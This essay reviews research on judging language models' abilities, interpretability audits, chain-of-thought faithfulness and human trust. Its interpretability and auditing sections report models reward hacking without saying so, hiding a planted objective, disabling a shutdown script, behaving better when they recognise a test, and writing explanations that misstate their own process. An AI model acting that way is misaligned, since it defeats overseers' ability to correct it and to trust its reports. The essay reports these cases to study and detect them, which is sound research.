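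Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology to see whether they could use the concepts they defined correctly. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They did better at deciding whether something was an example, getting about 27% of the answers wrong. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1.

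A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never gave people the same tasks. The lack of human results is a serious weakness, because without them nobody can tell how much of the 40% failure rate is peculiar to models. Giving a correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding, even for a student. The post still says people probably wouldn't fail as often as the models did, which seems right for rhyme schemes but less obvious for game theory.

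Another experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues avoids the problem because it compares a model only with itself. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether the result was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, did so below 2% of the time. This difference may overstate the progress, because when o3-mini had to grade answers it had written to its own questions, its grades conflicted with those answers about a third of the time.

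More recent studies suggest that part of the gap depends on how people run a model. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both good judges, but on algorithmic tasks their lists scored 0.26 and 0.08 lower than their judgments on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching reasoning on closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Opus. Testing GPT-5.1 only with reasoning off would therefore have understated its competence.

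Models show a similar gap when reasoning about other people's minds. A model may correctly say that a shopper can't know the crisps in a sealed tin are mouldy, but then predict that she will refuse to buy them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that better prompts and further training each recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is some evidence that the models already had the ability, but it is not conclusive. A prompt that reminds a model to consider what the shopper knows supplies part of the reasoning being tested, and further training may have taught the model something new.

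At least some recent models are still often inconsistent. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave models puzzles that required them to infer a rule from examples of changed grids and apply it to ten new grids. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, solved at least one of the ten for 93% of the rules, but all ten for only 23%. Someone who tested each rule on only one grid could easily credit the model with rules it applied only some of the time.

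### Failing a test without lacking the ability

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed test that a system lacks an ability. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models that write out their reasoning, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.

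The models did well on easy versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

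*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised several objections. The clearest is that a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every answer to those versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The results on the unsolvable versions are worthless as evidence about reasoning, because a perfect reasoner would also have scored zero.

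Lawsen's objection about the length of the answers is only partly right. A model needs about ten tokens (the pieces of text it produces one by one) to write each move, and some of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The table compares these token counts with the chance that an imaginary model would give a flawless answer if it got each move right 99% of the time and its errors were independent.

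| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

The limit rules out a full answer for 13 disks or more, but most of the models were already failing with fewer than nine. Lawsen concedes this in a revised version and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since some wrote that they would leave out the rest to keep the answer from getting too long. That may explain some failures, but not those in which a model made a wrong move.

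The last column suggests another explanation. A small, steady rate of slips is enough to make accuracy collapse as the puzzle grows, even if the model follows the right method throughout. This would also explain why supplying the method didn't help. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen takes this success as evidence that the models understood the solution and that only the format had held them back, but there were too few trials for firm conclusions. The models may also have seen many copies of the program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Mancoridis and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a model states a rule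 correctly and then fails to carry it out, but they count the failure as proof that the model never had the ability.

Asking a model to list every move in a puzzle and asking it to write a program that solves the puzzle suit different purposes. A correct program is enough for a user who needs the puzzle solved, and running it is an easy way to check it. But if a company wants an agent to carry out a thousand steps unattended, it matters a great deal how often the agent makes mistakes, even if the agent knows the method. A puzzle with altered rules would test understanding better than either a long list of moves or a familiar program.

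Later results count against the stronger conclusion that such models face a basic limit on reasoning. The tested models are long out of date, and in 2026 their successors solved famous open problems with proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. Producing such proofs takes more than writing text that merely resembles reasoning. However, the models could try again after a mistake, so those proofs do not show that a model can carry out a long procedure flawlessly on its first attempt.

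A single genuine success proves that a system can do something at least once, while a failure may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt, format or reasoning time. Tests that are too easy to pass are therefore the main concern for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, while someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability has more reason to worry about tests that a capable system might fail. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in use.

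## How far a model can be audited from the inside

Auditors who suspect that a model behaves differently when tested have a reason to examine what happens inside it. People who think we should trust a model only if we know how it works would want this even without that suspicion. So far, researchers can explain some of what a model does, but not most of it.

A language model sends each token of text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. An auditor who has the weights can record all these numbers, but must still find out what they represent and which of them affected the answer.

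### Reading activations with a probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose they want to detect when a coding agent cheats, for instance by editing the tests its program has to pass. They collect transcripts, label each one "cheating" or "honest", and record the activations h at one layer. They then search for a list of weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b positive for cheating and negative for honest work, where w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. If the probe also sorts new transcripts correctly, the activations contain information about cheating that a weighted sum can pick out.

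Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this kind of cheating while a model is working. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but probes suit monitoring because they need very little computation.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A probe could read a location on the map from Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks, yet the networks' directions still implied impossible streets. A probe may also learn something that only accompanies what its makers want to detect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it ought to lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

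Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose an agent cheats on one task in 10,000, and a probe catches 95% of the cheating but also flags 1% of honest work. In 10,000 tasks, the probe will flag about 100 honest ones and probably the one where the agent cheated, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

An auditor's biggest limitation is that somebody has to decide what to look for and label examples of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to do without labels by choosing single neurons based on the text that activates them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

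### Breaking activations into features

Single neurons are hard to use in an audit because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap think earlier researchers exaggerated the problem, but most of the field has tried to avoid it by using a sparse dictionary.

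The idea is to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few standard patterns:

h ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f shows how active that feature is on the current token. The dictionary may contain millions of features, but training penalises using many at once, so nearly all the f values are zero. A heavier penalty gives a shorter list of active features, which is easier to read, but a less accurate copy of the original activations. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages where it is most active. For example, a feature that is active on passages about Austin, Houston and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".

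In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The dictionary imitates what the neurons in each layer pass on to later layers, so it can stand in for those neurons. This let them draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt raised or lowered one another's activity.

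Researchers gave a model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed it with "Austin". In a graph of the model's internal features, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate others that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

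The graph describes the stand-in, which copies the real model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. They also treat as given which earlier words the model drew information from, so the graph doesn't show why the model used one word and not another. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they think even these show only a small fraction of the mechanism.

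Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries and came to regret measuring progress by copying error. The team kept reducing the error but could not say what a given amount of it meant for anyone using the dictionary. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers dictionaries powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but it prefers simpler tools when researchers already know what they want to find.

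Newer tools turn activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) improved one that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, and very noisy results at some positions had corrupted the average. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, but training rewards a description that lets the second copy rebuild the activations, whether or not it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

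### Changing a feature and watching the output

The best check on a graph is to change the real model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features while the model was processing the Dallas sentence, it answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that favour naming a capital made it give words that were not capitals.

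These experiments show that the features affected the answer, which a probe can't show. But researchers choose how much to change the features, and they may put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they replaced Texas with places that are not American states, they sometimes had to make a much larger change to alter the answer. Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is also automatic, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output, which avoid this problem.

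An intervention also can't rule out other causes. If suppressing a feature changes the answer, the feature matters, but the model may reach the same answer another way on a slightly different prompt.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Adding two small numbers is one of the most fully explained things a commercial language model does. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found that it used two parallel routes to the answer.

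| Stage | Rough route | Exact route |
|---|---|---|
| Register a number | It is near 57 | It ends in 9 |
| Combine the two | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. The labels "near 57" and "near 60" cover overlapping ranges, and 59 falls in both. The exact route relies on features that work like entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The rough route puts the sum near 92 and the exact route finds that it ends in 5, so the model needs both to get the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate picks out the right one if it is off by less than five. The model answers 95, which is 3 away from 92, rather than 85, which is 7 away.

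To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active on text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one passage, the model was about to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume was from 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

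They then asked the model how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This standard school method gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. The same two routes were active as before. Training had rewarded the model for predicting correct sums, and separately for imitating the way people explain sums, so it could learn to do both without its explanations matching its calculations.

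The difference matters for predicting mistakes. If the rough route is too far off while the exact route is right, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 for this sum. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so anyone who believed the model's account would probably blame the error on carrying. But forgetting to carry always makes an answer too low, whereas a bad rough estimate could also make it too high. The model's account also suggests that it could add numbers of any length by repeating the same steps, but the two routes give no reason to expect that.

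Even this explanation is incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that a journal's volume number calls for addition.

### Whether written reasoning matches the process

A user can't normally trace a model's features. The model's written reasoning would be a much easier way to explain an answer if it were faithful, meaning that it matched the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as it had written. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and it seems to have guessed.

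In the third case, the researchers gave the model a similar problem in which the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and said they had got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention it. In these cases, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For hints that involved something improper,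 such as information from unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%.

Chen's team also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that earned full reward for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

With rates this low, a reader can conclude very little from the absence of a suspicious remark. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint. If the model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it uses one and never otherwise, finding no mention lowers that chance only to 43%.

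However, the hints in Chen's experiment were easy to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model needed several steps of working to use a hint, it almost always wrote about the hint. Written reasoning is therefore more informative about things a model can't do without writing. It can also suggest explanations to test. Nanda and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Pro disable a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

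This reassurance may be weakening. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models need to write less, more of their reasoning will go unwritten, like the use of hints in Chen's study.

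Even a faithful explanation can be wrong about the world. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, asked language models to improve the settings of two kinds of software and to explain why their changes should work. In one task, the models could observe little of what their changes did, and they succeeded more often than they explained the success correctly, by 31 percentage points. In the other, they could observe much more, and correct explanations were more common than successes by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. The combined difference of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 33 to 91, but fluent explanation was clearly a poor guide to success in these two tasks.

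### Looking for a planted objective

To test whether an audit works, researchers need a model with a known fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about a study of odd preferences in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such preference was for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on some of these preferences.

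The model also began to do things nobody had directly trained it to do, such as ending poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. It had apparently learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, which Marks's team also trained it not to admit.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing its objective or how Marks's team had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. The successful teams used sparse dictionaries, attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective, and searches of the training data, which contained the invented documents. The result is good evidence that access to the weights and training data helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability.

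Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model with attribution graphs, though they knew what they were looking for. They found a feature for reward models' preferences that was active on all 100 short messages when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format. They also tested whether this and several related features affected the model's answers. After a question about law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%, both preferences from the invented study. When the researchers suppressed the features, the rates fell to 6% and 0%.

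When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because of a separate habit that training had attached to recipes in general. Suppressing the same features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so someone who saw only that experiment could have missed the stronger cause.

Marks's team could check the auditing teams' answers because it had planted the objective. Auditors of a real model can't check their findings this way. If they find nothing, they may have missed a hidden objective, and if they find one problem, they don't know how many others remain.

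Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 2.7% if the audit would find such an objective 75% of the time, but only to 9.1% if it would find one 10% of the time. Three successes out of four are weak support for the 75% figure, because four teams are very few and they all examined the same model. An objective that came from a set of invented documents may also be much easier to find than one that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Lindsey and colleagues say of their own methods that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

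Researchers can still use planted faults to compare methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that had been deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the training data. That removes one of the doubts about the earlier experiment, though the fault was still planted.

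### The audit of a model in use

No outsider has yet published an audit that explains how a leading model works and rules out hidden faults. The nearest thing is an argument that the risk is low, which an outsider then examines. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere but has gone unnoticed. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of the models' actual training, and an assessment of the finished models.

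Anthropic claims only that each of these reasons makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. For example, if training taught models to do well in assessments without making them safe, both Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones would be misleading. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

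METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

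The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR audited an argument about the models rather than the models themselves. Anthropic could also have redacted or vetoed the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. The criticism they published supports this, but an auditor who needs the company's permission to report a failure is in a weak position. Their main reason for reassurance will also stop applying as models become more capable.

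Better access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Unlike an accountant, who can check a company's books against agreed rules, an auditor of a language model must first decide what would count as passing.

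### How much interpretability can deliver

Nanda and colleagues have given up on explaining a whole network in the near future because near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach to them, though they don't rule it out or want everyone to stop trying. Their team now picks a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they help. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside models, but over the past year it has concentrated on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including working out why Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

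Chris Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, is more hopeful about the original goal. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a fair reply to the claim that the task is impossible. Researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain. But biologists have studied many of their subjects for decades or centuries, far longer than any AI model stays in use.

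Practical work may also drift away from understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. It adds that a tool for putting activations into words may invent the thoughts people use it to monitor. Nanda and colleagues accept that a test can stop measuring what matters and recommend regularly looking for ways it could mislead. They also accept that open-ended curiosity might produce bigger breakthroughs than their approach.

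The best argument for partial understanding is a case where it corrected a false result. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted that pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model to do this, and running more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

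Subtracting the pattern only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests, so the true rate of misbehaviour may have been higher than 8%. It may also have been lower, if the change disrupted something else. The experiment was good evidence that the original 0% was wrong, but it could not show how often the model would misbehave in use.

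## Whether people's trust in language models has followed the evidence

Hardly anyone who asks a language model a question has read an audit of it, so people decide whether to act on the answer based on what they can see or have heard.

The most immediate cue people have for whether to trust an answer is how it reads. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research showing that people may take fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility even when it doesn't reflect accuracy. When a person is speaking, fluency is some evidence of knowledge, because a student who hasn't read the book usually struggles to talk about it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

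Many answers also mention an authority without giving the reader a way to check it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied real chatbot conversations. Of the answers containing something a user could check, about 32% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

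Personal experience is better evidence because it is a kind of track record, but users can count only the errors they notice. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and a user notices two of them. She will think it is right 98% of the time, when it is right 90% of the time. She is also most likely to miss errors in subjects she knows little about, which is where she most needs the model's help.

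People may also go by benchmark scores, which have the weaknesses already described, or by the maker's reputation, which gives little idea of which questions a new model will get wrong. Outside evaluators are the best substitute in principle because they have time and access that users lack. But there are few of them, and some need the company's permission to publish, as METR did for its review of Anthropic's risk report. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want trust to rest on demonstrated competence, on claims that people can test and refute, and on good intellectual conduct. Users can observe very little of this in a single answer.

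### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Reliance is calibrated when both shares are low, but a person's average level of trust doesn't show whether both shares are low.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and three people decide which to accept.

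| How the person decides | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60 answers at random | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 40% | 60% | 52 |
| Accepts everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Accepts only the right answers | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% | 100 |

The person who accepts answers at random trusts the model, on average, exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, but she makes the fewest correct decisions. She would still get a perfect score on a survey that asked how often the model was right. To find out whether trust has followed the evidence, researchers therefore have to compare people's decisions with whether each answer was correct.

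Even these rates don't measure why a user accepted an answer. Karnatak and colleagues point out that one user may accept a right answer after examining the evidence, and another because the interface encouraged her to. Both get the same score, although only the first has good reason to believe the answer.

### What people can tell from reading an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in models' answers with the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers, which users don't normally see. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

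One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 59% or 60%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the probabilities about which answers were wrong.

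In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only a statement of how sure the model was. However, people responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Matching the wording to the model's confidence looks like an easy improvement, but the researchers only selected from existing responses, and it did not make people's own answers to the questions more accurate.

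Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly. Newer models make fewer errors in ordinary use, so the same confidence would be less excessive today, but people may not find the remaining errors any easier to spot.

People also have to guess how a model will do on questions they haven't asked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they kept their estimate, often sensibly, since an answer about a television comedy is little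 evidence of skill at arithmetic. A program trained on their responses predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

People misjudge what a model can do when its abilities don't go together the way a person's do. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a football player held after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

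A more capable model can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People learn to use the weaker model only for arithmetic, so all the answers they get from it are right. Someone who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks it 100 questions in each, the 100 single-variable answers will be wrong.

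Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with eight real models. Let b be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer correctly. The person scores b if the answer is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, where α sets how heavily trust in a wrong answer is penalized. This corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1, that threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 had the highest average score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 99, the threshold is 99%, and GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379.

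The reversal is weak evidence on its own because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the strictest threshold, and the beliefs came from the program's predictions of what people would think. Participants had seen only one answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. The examples still show that the ways we ordinarily judge people's expertise can mislead us when we apply them to a model.

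### Whether explanations help people decide

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. An explanation that doesn't match the process that produced the answer could still help a reader find a mistake in the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and published their analysis plan beforehand. They used 12 factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They prepared right and wrong answers to each question, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

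In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report a smaller experiment with hard science and mathematics problems. They divided participants into groups of 25 and gave each person eight answers, half of them wrong. Some groups saw the model's written reasoning or a summary of it. Others saw a separate explanation that either defended the answer or gave arguments for and against it.

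| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 68% | 27% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | 77% | 20% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 54% | 40% |
| Palod and colleagues | Full written reasoning | 54% | 25% |
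| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the reasoning | 51% | 34% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 58% | 26% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 47% | 32% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations mostly made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Links to sources reduced both over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and the rejection of right answers, even though people clicked on a link only about 28% of the time. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the reduction in over-reliance. Over-reliance was high partly because the questions were chosen to be ones that people's intuitions get wrong, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

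People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 wrong explanations did so. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier research consistent with this, in which explanations helped only when people could verify the answer, and people verified it only when this took little effort.

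Palod and colleagues say in their abstract that written reasoning makes people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures support this for right answers, but people accepted 54% of the wrong ones with or without the reasoning. Giving arguments on both sides is promising and produced the lowest over-reliance. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

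Trusting a language model less doesn't necessarily lead people to rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a model's answers to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the interface, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Programmers have unusually good opportunities to learn from experience, since they use language models daily and can run the code they produce. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that tested how well programmers judge the benefits. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random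 whether the developer could use AI tools.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that the saving had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On these figures, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but a typical developer would estimate afterwards that it had taken 80. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that experts in economics and machine learning had also forecast reductions, of 39% and 38%.

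METR's trial was small and doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. Less experienced developers gained the most, while METR's volunteers already knew their projects thoroughly. In the long run, METR's trial matters more for showing that people can use a tool for months and still misjudge whether it saves them time.

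METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

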